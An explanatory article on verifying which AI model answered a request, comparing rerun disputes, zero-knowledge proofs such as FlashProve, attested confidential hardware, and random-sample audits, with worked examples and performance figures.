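When nobody objects, the overhead is very low. The provider doesn't have to seal its trace in advance, and the settings that make its own runs repeatable slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. Both runs used 32-bit numbers, so a provider that normally uses 16 bits would lose more speed. Disputes on four models took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the operators in two. During the search, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model. Splitting the operators into 12 groups reduced the search to about three rounds on BERT-large, a smaller language model.

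The tests on Qwen3-8B covered only the prediction of one token. For a whole reply, Yao and colleagues propose searching for the first disputed token and then for the operator that caused the disagreement. They also propose a fixed rule for choosing between tokens with almost equal scores, because permitted rounding differences could otherwise lead two servers that both ran the model correctly to choose different tokens.

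### Paying someone to look

An optimistic scheme protects nobody if no one reruns the answers. Yao and colleagues calculate how large the penalty S must be to make cheating unprofitable:

S > (C − C′) / (d − ε)

Here C is the cost of running the advertised model, C′ is the cost of running a cheaper one, d is the probability of catching a cheat, and ε is the probability of punishing an honest provider by mistake. Suppose an honest run costs 10 units, a cheap one costs 2, and checks catch 5% of cheats. With no false alarms, the penalty must exceed 8/0.05 = 160 units. If 4% of honest runs were wrongly punished, it would have to exceed 8/(0.05 − 0.04) = 800 units. Yao and colleagues had no false alarms in tests on 1,000 inputs.

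Their calculation for challengers is less convincing. They show that a challenger profits from challenging a false answer as long as its share of the penalty exceeds its costs. But the challenger has to rerun an answer before it knows whether the answer is false, so checking becomes less profitable as the scheme deters more cheating. If each rerun costs 4 units and the challenger receives half of a 160-unit penalty, it breaks even when one answer in 20 is false. If only one in 1,000 is false, it spends about 4,000 units to earn 80.

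TAO also includes random audits, funded by user fees. Because the auditors are paid even when they find nothing wrong, these audits are probably a more reliable deterrent than volunteers looking for rewards. Arun and colleagues leave payment as an open question. They also warn that servers may fail together if they rent machines in the same data centre.

As with any rerun, the challenger needs the weights. If the weights are secret, the provider decides who receives a copy, and a customer who suspects the provider has little reason to trust a challenger the provider picked.

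## The case for proving every step

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let a second server rerun its model, and a spot check of its trace may miss a single altered neuron. A succinct proof avoids both problems. After the run, the provider does extra work to produce a file that anyone can check without the weights, a graphics card or a second, honest server. If the file passes the check, every step was correct, apart from a chance of error so small that designers ignore it.

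Any check short of proving every step relies partly on luck or trust. A path test can miss an error by picking the wrong path, and a dispute needs at least one honest server. A valid proof establishes two of the six claims that people want a record to support: that each step follows from the one before, and that the committed weights produced the answer.

Most of these proofs are zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). They hide the weights, take far less work to check than the original run took, and consist of a single file. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have had a correct trace. This addresses the objection in *FlashProve-Next* that some consistent trace exists for every digest.

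### Checking a matrix product at one random point

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which the sumcheck protocol can check. The small layer from the Freivalds' check example multiplies a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the activations (5, 6) to get (17, 39). This time the verifier has only commitments to the weights and activations.

1. The verifier draws a line through the two outputs, with 17 at r = 0 and 39 at r = 1. The line is 17 + 22r. It picks a random r, say 3, where the line reaches 83.
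2. The two rows of weights combine in the same way. A line through 1 and 3 reaches 7 at r = 3, and a line through 2 and 4 reaches 8. If the outputs are right, 7 × 5 + 8 × 6 must also be 83.
3. The prover draws a line through 7 and 8, which is 7 + t, and another through 5 and 6, which is 5 + t. It multiplies them and sends the result, g(t) = 35 + 12t + t².
4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 35 + 48 = 83. It then picks a random t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 99.
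5. The prover shows that at this point the committed weights give 11 and the committed activations give 9. Since 11 × 9 = 99, the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims (17, 40). The line through the outputs becomes 17 + 23r, which reaches 86 at r = 3. The true g adds up to 83, so the prover has to send a false g, such as 35 + 15t + t². This passes the test in step 4, because 35 + 51 = 86. But at t = 4 it gives 111, while the commitments still give 99. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so with 2^128 possible values of t, the prover has almost no chance of getting one where they agree.

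Each round of the protocol halves the number of terms in the sum, so a neuron with 4,096 inputs takes 12 rounds. The verifier doesn't need to see the 4,096 products. For a prompt of many tokens, the activations form a matrix with one column per token, and the protocol uses another random point to combine the columns.

The activations entering a layer are the outputs of an earlier one, so the value 9 in the last step becomes a new claim for the verifier to check. The verifier can work back through the network until it reaches the prompt, which it already knows. This is the idea behind GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. In *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, Shahabi considers it especially suitable for deep networks because of their layered structure.

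Freivalds' check relied on secret random numbers, but here the numbers can be public as long as the prover commits to its data before learning them. The prover can avoid a long exchange of messages by using the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which derives each number by hashing everything the prover has sent so far. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this heuristic in a provable version of the DeepSeek model.

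Real systems do all this with remainders after division by a large prime. This arithmetic is exact, which makes it easy to prove, but chips normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic. Developers therefore convert the model to integers before proving anything about it.

### Looking up the steps that aren't multiplication

Sumcheck works well for additions and multiplications, but networks also contain steps such as φ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Proof systems usually handle these steps with a table of every permitted input and its output. For whole numbers from −2 to 2, the rows are (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

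Suppose a layer applies φ to 2, −1 and 2. The prover has to show that its three input-output pairs, (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2), are in the table. After the prover has committed to the pairs, the verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10. Each pair then becomes a single number, the input plus 10 times the output. The prover's pairs become 22, −1 and 22, and the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22.

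The prover then commits to how often it used each row, which is once for −1 and twice for 22. Finally, the verifier picks a random number β, and these two sums must match:

1/(β + 22) + 1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22)

With β = 3, both sides are 0.58. If the prover had recorded φ(−1) as 1, that pair would have become 9, which no row of the table gives, and the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), about 0.083, instead of 0.5. The prover would pass only if its counts happened to make the two sides match, and it has to commit to those counts before it learns β. Since both sides are sums, the verifier can use sumcheck again instead of adding them up itself.

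Lookups also handle rounding. Repeated multiplication makes the integers grow, so the model has to keep scaling them down. To show that 1,234 divided by 100 rounds down to 12, the prover supplies the remainder, 34. The verifier checks that 12 × 100 + 34 = 1,234 and that 34 is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 99. A prover that claimed 11 would need a remainder of 134, which isn't in the table.

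Attention uses an exponential, which would require a huge lookup table if its inputs covered a wide range. Designers can split each input into smaller parts, look up the exponential of each part, and multiply the results, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

### How one false step spreads

The verifier still opens only a small part of a sealed record. With a Merkle tree over the raw activations, a few openings would prove very little. If one of a million numbers is false, 128 random openings have about a 0.013% chance of finding it. Many proof systems use the same kind of tree but add redundancy to the data before sealing it, so that changing one number changes most of the leaves.

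The numbers 5 and 6 lie on the line 5 + t. Continuing that line to eight positions gives

5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12

If the prover changes the 6 to a 7, the line becomes 5 + 2t, and the eight positions become

5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19

Only the first position is unchanged. Longer lists need higher-degree polynomials, but the principle is the same. Engineers call this an error-correcting code, and a similar one lets CDs play despite scratches.

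A prover can stretch a false trace just as it can a true one, so the code alone isn't enough. The code is useful because it stretches the mistakes as well. In the eight-step trace from the dispute between two servers, suppose the prover records 61 instead of 60 at the sixth step, then computes the later steps correctly from 61. Subtracting what the rule gives from what the trace contains at each step leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0.

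A polynomial of degree seven passes through these eight values. It already has seven zeros, the most it can have, so it can't be zero anywhere else. The verifier can therefore find the mistake by testing the rule at any new point, using the stretched inputs and results. If the rule multiplies two recorded values, the polynomial has a higher degree and could have a few more zeros, but a random point is still extremely unlikely to be one of them.

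The prover might also seal a list that isn't the stretched version of anything. To rule this out, the verifier can ask for a random mixture of several lists. Suppose the prover seals the lists for 5 + t and 1 + 2t, with the values at each position stored together in one leaf. The verifier asks for twice the first list plus the second, and the prover answers 11 + 4t. The verifier opens the leaf at t = 7, finds 12 and 15, and confirms that 2 × 12 + 15 and 11 + 4 × 7 are both 39. If a false list disagrees with every valid one in at least half of its positions, the probability that 128 random openings all miss the problem is at most 2^−128.

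The polynomial commitments that Baser and colleagues use can do the same job with shorter openings, but they require someone to generate a secret number and destroy it. Systems based only on hashes avoid this weakness, but their proofs are larger and they have to stretch and hash a lot of data.

An opening in the path test reveals real weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover mixes random numbers into the data before stretching it. The opened values then look random, as long as the verifier doesn't open too many.

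### Bringing the cost down

The main objection to these proofs has always been the computation they require. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, reports that zkLLM, from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than inference.

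Researchers have tried several ways to make these proofs faster. Qu, Sun and colleagues presented *zkGPT*, a proof system designed for language models, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had found that existing systems either didn't support these models or were far too slow. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves the generation of a whole reply, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Even the faster rate is less than three tokens a second, and GPT-2 is very small by today's standards.

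*NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) produces a separate proof for each layer. Each proof has a constant size, and dcolley reports that checking one takes 24 milliseconds, so checking 80 layers would take about two seconds. The proofs cover the whole run only if each layer's committed output is the next layer's committed input. A customer who checks only some of the layers gets the weaker assurance of a random sample.

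Until recently, model size was as much of an obstacle as speed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that earlier systems could handle only models of up to around 13 billion weights. The company Attestable claimed in August 2026 to prove 53 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found nothing public that would let outsiders repeat the test.

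### FlashProve and a model with 400 billion weights

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company released on 2 November along with its code and a technical report. The team included researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. Team member Roy Rinberg had also worked on detecting stolen weights by rerunning models. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion weights.

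Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its expert layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 sub-networks called experts, and one more expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion weights. 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that FlashProve proves the computation of only the experts that ran, and also that the router chose them correctly. The proof hides the weights, the activations and which experts ran, but not the model's architecture.

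The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes and adds 2.15 gigabytes of data to store. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The limit probably exists because each proof opens some of the encoded weights, and the random numbers that hide them can protect only so many openings. A customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, including the commitment and a proof that the provider prepared it correctly.

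To prove an answer, the provider repeats the run from a record of the prompt and reply. It keeps the results of the matrix multiplications, rounding and nonlinear steps, then produces a proof that ties them to the commitment. The model's weights fill about 232 gigabytes, but one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough because the software holds the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the card in pieces.

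Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes the proof as hash-based, which Anthropic says protects it against quantum computers. The target is 128-bit security, so forging a proof should take around 2^128 attempts.

On one Nvidia H100, a single proof for 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens a second. Proving 24 requests together takes about 223 seconds, which raises the speed to 110 tokens a second. Batching saves time because the requests share the openings that tie their proofs to the weights. A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens a second, but the developers consider it unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes of memory.

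The only earlier proof of the same model came from an open-source system called VerInf:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | one Nvidia DGX Spark | one Nvidia H100 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds |
| Size of proof | 93.6 gigabytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to verify | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

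Some of the difference in proving time comes from the hardware, because a DGX Spark is a desktop computer and an H100 is a data-centre chip. Hardware explains little of the difference in verification time, because both systems used ordinary processors with a similar number of cores. FlashProve verifies a proof in 21 seconds on a single thread, so a customer could check one on a laptop.

Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The lower figure comes from batches of 24 and the upper from the heaviest load the team tested. Both figures compare proving with prefill alone, on an 8-bit version of the model running on eight H100s. If prefill is three to ten times as fast as decoding for this model too, proving a long reply to a short prompt might take only about 7 to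 32 times as much GPU time as the original run.

### What one proof covers

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, counting the prompt and the reply together. That's enough for a short question and answer, but not for long conversations or most work by AI agents.

In the main test, each proof covered only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt. The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the window, nearly all of which belonged to the prompt. The model has to process the whole window anyway, and the proving time didn't change measurably when the team had FlashProve check every token of a reply. The speed in that case was 39.1 tokens a second, counting only the reply tokens.

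The proof shows that each of these tokens had the highest score at its position, which is how greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) picks tokens. The proof doesn't show that a provider drew a token fairly at a higher temperature, which would also require a proof about the random numbers. Many chatbots draw their tokens at random, so their ordinary replies wouldn't pass this test.

The proof also applies to an integer model, which the team made by converting a third party's public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. A server would normally run a floating-point version, which can give slightly different scores, and the proof doesn't establish how closely the two agree.

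To check a proof, the customer needs the complete input as well as the output. If a provider secretly adds a system prompt, a proof for the customer's own text will fail unless the hidden prompt did not change the chosen tokens. That protects customers, but a provider with a confidential system prompt would have to reveal it or find a way to prove something about the prompt without showing it.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover only the transformer computation of a single inference. An AI agent may run a model many times and use search results between runs, and a provider that hosts the search tool could invent those results. The model would then process false information without making any arithmetic errors.

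### Checking the proof system itself

A subtle mistake in the design of a proof system could let a forged proof pass. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this risk for a different proof system, VEIL. VEIL's guarantees depended on about 30 pages of delicate arguments that no outside expert had reviewed, so its developers turned to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

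The FlashProve team did the same, partly because Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped build the system, and people can find it hard to audit an AI's choices. The Lean proofs cover three properties of the protocol: an honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), a false claim has almost no chance of passing (soundness), and the proof doesn't leak the weights (zero knowledge).

The release includes one verifier written in Lean and a faster one in C++. Lean guarantees that the slower verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one has no such guarantee, but the two agreed on every test proof. The team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that actually runs match. Lean can check that a theorem is proved but not that it's the theorem the paper describes, so someone has to read the Lean statements and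 compare them with the paper.

Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. This poses little risk to customers, because a sound verifier should reject any invalid proof. The greater risk is to the provider, since a bug in how the program hides its data could expose secret weights.

### After the answer has gone out

Users won't wait a minute or more for each chatbot reply, so FlashProve sends the answer first and proves it later on separate hardware. If an attacker has tampered with the server, a user may act on a malicious reply before discovering that it has no valid proof. A later proof also can't undo a leak of private data.

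For a service handling a million requests of 1,024 tokens a day, proving every answer in batches of 24 would also keep about 108 H100s running around the clock and produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs daily. That's much less than the petabyte or more that raw traces would take up, but a customer would have to download 19 megabytes to check a few kilobytes of text. A provider could reduce both the computation and the data by proving only a random selection of its answers.

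Full proofs make more sense when a few answers matter a lot. Anthropic suggests a company could prove that a model had used at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in a piece of software and found none. At the current context limit, this would require at least 977 proofs, which would take about two and a half hours to generate on one H100. The proofs would total about 18 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take more than four and a half hours.

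Regulators could ask for proofs too, for example to confirm that a company's chips were running approved models. The proofs would show that those runs took place, but the company could still have trained another model at the same time. To find that out, regulators would need to know how much computing power the company had and account for all of it.

Proving every step in practice is still some way off. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory has plans to deploy it.

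## The case for trusting attested hardware

Attested hardware requires far less computation than proving every step. The server's processor hashes the software as it loads and signs a statement containing the hash, and the model then runs at close to its normal speed. The argument for this approach is that a customer who knows which program and weights a machine loaded, and that nobody can interfere with the machine, has little reason to check the arithmetic.

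A trusted execution environment keeps others from interfering with a computation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes a design for protecting requests on their way to AI services, defines it as a region of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or modify. For language models, this is often a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. A measurement is the hash of the software loaded into the virtual machine, and an attestation is the signed statement containing that measurement.

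### From start-up to the first prompt

Tinfoil, which sells inference on this kind of hardware, describes each step in detail. Its documents are a vendor's account of its own product, although the security-critical code is public. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, a server starts as follows:

1. The firmware, which is the first code to run, sets up the virtual machine. The processor measures it.
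2. The kernel, the core of the operating system, loads along with a short line of settings. The processor measures both.
3. One of those settings is the hash of a configuration file, which lists the software and weights for this server. The boot program checks that the file on disk has that hash.
4. The kernel attaches the disk that holds the weights, and the inference software starts.

The boot program also checks an attestation from each Nvidia graphics card and shuts the process down if a card isn't running in confidential mode.

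During start-up, the virtual machine generates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the secret key in its encrypted memory and puts the public key in the attestation. The processor signs the attestation with a key derived from a secret that AMD or Intel built into the chip.

Before sending a prompt, the customer's software makes four checks:

1. It verifies the signature on the attestation, using the chip maker's root certificate.
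2. It fetches the expected measurement from Sigstore, a public append-only log. GitHub, the site where Tinfoil publishes its code, built the software on its own machines and recorded the measurement there.
3. It compares the expected measurement with the one in the attestation.
4. It opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the public key from the attestation.

The fourth check ensures that only the machine holding the secret key can read the prompt. Otherwise, an ordinary server could show the customer a genuine machine's attestation and then answer the prompt itself.

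The log shows which program GitHub built, but not whether it matches the published source code. An auditor can check this by rebuilding the program, because the same source always produces the same bytes. Tinfoil considers this too slow to do on every connection, so most customers depend on someone else having done it.

Customers of Tinfoil's inference service also check the model's server indirectly, through a router that runs in its own confidential virtual machine and checks the model servers for them. The router's code fixes which GitHub repository (a project's public folder of code) may supply each model, but it accepts the latest release from that repository. Tinfoil could therefore change a model's weights by publishing a new release. The change would be public, and the router lists the releases it is using, but customers would have to check the releases to notice it.

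### Checking the weights on every read

An attestation covers what the machine loaded at start-up, but the inference software reads the weights from disk later. In its February 2026 account, Tinfoil solves this by having the processor measure in advance both the Merkle root of the weight files and the code that will check the files against that root.

Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models. It packs the files into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks, and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root goes into the configuration file. Changing a single weight would change the root, and in turn the configuration file's hash, the kernel's settings and the measurement in the attestation.

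A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity does the checking. Android phones have used it since 2013 to protect their system software. Whenever the inference software reads a block, dm-verity hashes it, computes the hashes up the tree to the root, and returns an error instead of the data if the result doesn't match the expected root.

A verifier does this same calculation with a Merkle opening, but here the provider's own machine does it. The customer can rely on the result because the processor's measurement includes the kernel that does the checking.

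Tinfoil rejects the simpler design of checking a signature on the files once, before loading them, because whoever controls the host machine could swap the files between the check and the read.

In Tinfoil's tree, each parent has 128 children. The children's hashes take 128 × 32 = 4,096 bytes, exactly one block, so the tree needs one block of hashes for every 128 blocks of data, plus a few for the upper levels. That agrees with the 0.8% extra storage Tinfoil measured. For the 140 gigabytes of Llama-2-70B, the extra storage would be about 1.1 gigabytes.

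Building the image for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with dm-verity's checks. The checks end once the weights are in the graphics card's memory, so they don't slow down the model's answers.

Anyone can run Modelwrap on an open model and compare the roots. If the weights are secret, customers can confirm only that the root hasn't changed, not that it belongs to the advertised model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) suggests having an auditing program test the secret weights in its own confidential virtual machine and issue a certificate that ties the score to the weights' hash. The inference server runs public software that hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its attestation. A customer could then learn how well the model in use had scored on, say, a security test without seeing the weights.

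### Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs a much larger system of this kind for AI features that need a bigger model than a phone can hold. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) presents the system mainly as a way to keep users' data private, even from Apple's own staff. But the phone has to check what software a server is running before sending it that data, so the mechanism is similar to Tinfoil's.

Apple records the measurements of all its server software in a public append-only log. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. If Apple ran unlisted software, phones would not send requests to the servers running it. The servers also have no remote login, which administrators could otherwise use to change a machine after its attestation.

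Outsiders can see less of Apple's code than of Tinfoil's. Apple publishes the compiled programs but only some of the source code, so researchers have to read machine code to work out what much of the software does. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a program after its release enters the log, during which phones might trust software that no outsider has inspected.

The security company Trail of Bits raised a more basic objection in *PCC* (2024), warning that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". A user who suspected Apple would still have to rely on Apple's signature.

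Apple has since reduced this problem for part of the system. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards. Attestation there depends on keys from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so one company's key wouldn't be enough to fake it. Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the host machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

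### How much speed it costs

Confidential mode barely affects the graphics card's arithmetic. The slowdown comes mostly from encrypting the commands and data that pass between the processor and the card, and between cards. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith at Mozilla Anonym, 2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company.

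| Test | Graphics cards | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | one H100 | Llama-2-7B | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | one B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 1.5% |
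| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |

Software accounts for much of the wide range. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the card took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the server sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

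The losses of 34% to 39% occurred instead because confidential mode made the server wait for each new token to finish copying back from the card. Normally, the server copies a token while the card works on the next one. With a patch that removed the wait, a single card running a model with 72 billion weights lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of prompt and reply length.

Traffic between cards is harder to avoid. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight cards, throughput fell by about 14% for replies of 256 tokens but about 1% for replies of 2,048, because most of the traffic comes from processing the prompt. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, small jobs also slow down the most. Users may notice the longer delay before a reply starts more than the lower throughput. In the Mozilla test, that delay grew by 22% for the smaller model and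 28% for the larger one.

The H100's figures also reflect weaker protection. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between cards, while the generation that includes the B200 was designed to encrypt both. Even so, the worst loss in the table means using about 1.6 times as much GPU time, which is tiny compared with the computation a full proof requires.

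### A correct attestation and a wrong answer

Attestation covers several things that FlashProve leaves out. The measured software includes the code that draws tokens at random, so attestation works at any temperature. It also works for conversations of any length. A provider that wanted to add a hidden system prompt or shorten the context window would have to do so in the measured code or configuration, where an auditor could find the change.

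But an attestation identifies a program without showing that the program works. If a bug in the inference software makes the small network output 5 instead of the correct 2, the measurement still matches the published code, and every signature is valid. A faulty chip could also produce the 5 while running correct software. Rerunning the model or checking the trace might reveal either error, but checking the attestation would not.

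The program might also be harmful by design. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a measurement shows a customer that the code is good only if someone has audited the source and the build is reproducible. An attacker could exploit a security flaw in the code after start-up and take control of the machine without changing its measurement. This is one reason Apple and Tinfoil try to minimize the software on their servers.

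Another weakness of attestation as a record is that the customer can't prove to a court that a reply came from the attested machine. The customer's software can verify this because the reply arrived over the right connection. But both ends of an encrypted connection share the keys that protect its contents, so the customer could have made up the reply. The attested software could solve this by signing a hash of each prompt and reply with a key named in the attestation. The inference chain proposed by Krishnan and colleagues partly does this, since its entries can combine an attestation with hashes of the input and output.

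An attestation also describes only one machine. A regulator who receives a valid one learns nothing about what the company's other servers are running.

### The chip maker and the building

*FlashProve-Next* objects that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to avoid leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. Anyone who obtained a valid signing key could attest to software that had never run. The method also needs particular graphics cards and, according to *FlashProve-Next*, doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips.

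Physical security is a more immediate concern, because researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on trusted hardware from both Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks, which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) again describes as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD doesn't plan any mitigations.

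That position is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but much less reassuring if the suspect is the provider, which may own the machine and keep it in its own building. Intel (2025) advises people who rely on attestations to understand how the machines are physically protected, and adds that an owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. A customer could then at least insist on a machine in the data centre of a company with no stake in the result.

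Apple plans for attackers who can get at its servers. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and arming a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors further checks when the server reaches the data centre. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who broke into one server couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. In the Google data centres, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the system. Users can't inspect these machines themselves, but they can read a report from Apple (2025) in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the company's claims about its controls over how it prepared the servers in the year to July 2025.

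## How much a random sample catches, and who draws it

A verifier who thinks full proofs require too much computation and doesn't trust the chip maker can still check a random part of the provider's work. Advocates of spot checks and of full proofs disagree about whether this is enough. It depends on how much of the record is false and whether the provider can influence which parts the verifier picks.

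### One false part or many

Suppose a sealed record has M parts, b of them are false, and the verifier checks s different parts at random. Write C(M, s) for the number of ways to choose s things out of M, which is the number of possible samples. A sample misses every false part only if all its members come from the M − b true ones, and there are C(M − b, s) such samples. So

probability of missing = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

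If two of ten parts are false and three different parts are checked at random, the chance that all three checks land on true parts is 56/120, or about 47%. The first check lands on a true part with probability 8/10, the second with 7/9 if the first did, and the third with 6/8 if both did, and multiplying these gives the same result.

If only one part is false, the probability of catching it is s/M, the fraction of the record that the verifier checks, so a 95% chance of catching it requires checking 95% of the record. The probability rises quickly as the number of false parts grows. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the formula to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a customer. If the verifier checks 10 of 200 training steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% when one step is false, 22.8% when five are false, and 40.9% when ten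 are false.

Stronger cryptography doesn't improve these odds, because a perfect proof of one part gives no information about the others. Full proof systems also add redundancy to the trace before sealing it, which a sample from the raw trace lacks.

A verifier can also try to check the parts that look suspicious. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, the provider reports the model's error and the size of the change to its weights at each step, and most of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the most unusual reports. When five of 100 steps changed the weights four times as fast as agreed, 12 checks gave the same 90% chance of hitting one as 37 random checks, and the audit took 49% less time. When the provider instead skipped five updates, none of them ranked as unusual, so the method needed 46 checks and took 38% longer. The experimenters knew where the false steps were, so a real auditor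 would be worse at choosing the number of checks. The provider also writes the reports and could make its false steps look ordinary.

### Sealing every boundary and proving a few chunks

Lim and Yong built a sampling protocol for inference that combines sealed activations with cryptographic proofs. They work at TrueOpen, a company that plans to use it in an inference network. An audit goes as follows:

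1. The provider runs an exact integer version of the model and divides the run into chunks. There are two chunks per transformer block and three more, which makes 163 for Llama-2-70B.
2. The provider commits to the numbers at every boundary. Neighbouring chunks share one commitment, so the output of one can't differ from the input of the next.
3. A random draw then selects some of the chunks between the first and the last.
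4. The provider proves the arithmetic in the selected chunks, and always in the first and last.
5. The verifier works out independently which chunks the provider had to prove, and rejects the answer if any proof is missing or wrong. It also checks the first chunk against the prompt and the last against the answer.

Proving both ends prevents the provider from attaching a valid record to a different prompt or changing the answer afterwards. In a simulated service, the verifier rejected a batch in which the provider had changed one token after finishing the proof. But both ends can be correct even if something in between is false.

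In the test on Llama-2-70B, the draw selected three of the 161 chunks between the ends. If one of those 161 was false, the probability of catching it was 3/161, or 1.86%. With 20 samples, it would have been 12.4%. If eight chunks were false, 20 samples would have had about a 66% chance of catching at least one.

Repeated audits increase the chance of catching a provider that cheats repeatedly, but a provider that cheats only once faces only one draw. If the provider falsifies one chunk in every run and each audit makes a fresh draw, the probability that k audits all miss is (158/161)^k. It takes 37 audits to reach a 50% chance of catching the provider, and 160 to reach 95%.

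The number of false chunks depends on why the provider is cheating. A provider that runs a cheaper model throughout would make nearly every chunk false, because the recorded numbers wouldn't follow from the committed weights. Even if only half the chunks were false, three random samples would include at least one false chunk about 87% of the time.

A provider that wants to change a particular answer is much harder to catch. In principle, it could run the real model almost to the end, replace the numbers that enter the last chunk, and compute that chunk correctly from the replacements. Only the chunk before it would be false. This saves no money, but a provider might do it if the answer matters enough. Lim and Yong don't claim that every answer can be changed this way, but they treat a single false chunk as the worst case.

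### What a smaller sample saves

Lim and Yong proved different numbers of chunks from one run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to see how proving time and proof size change with the sample size. Proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds and produced about 27 megabytes of proofs. The table gives the time and proof size for smaller samples as percentages of these totals. The last column assumes one false chunk somewhere between the ends.

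| Random samples | Chunks proved | Time | Proof size | Probability of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
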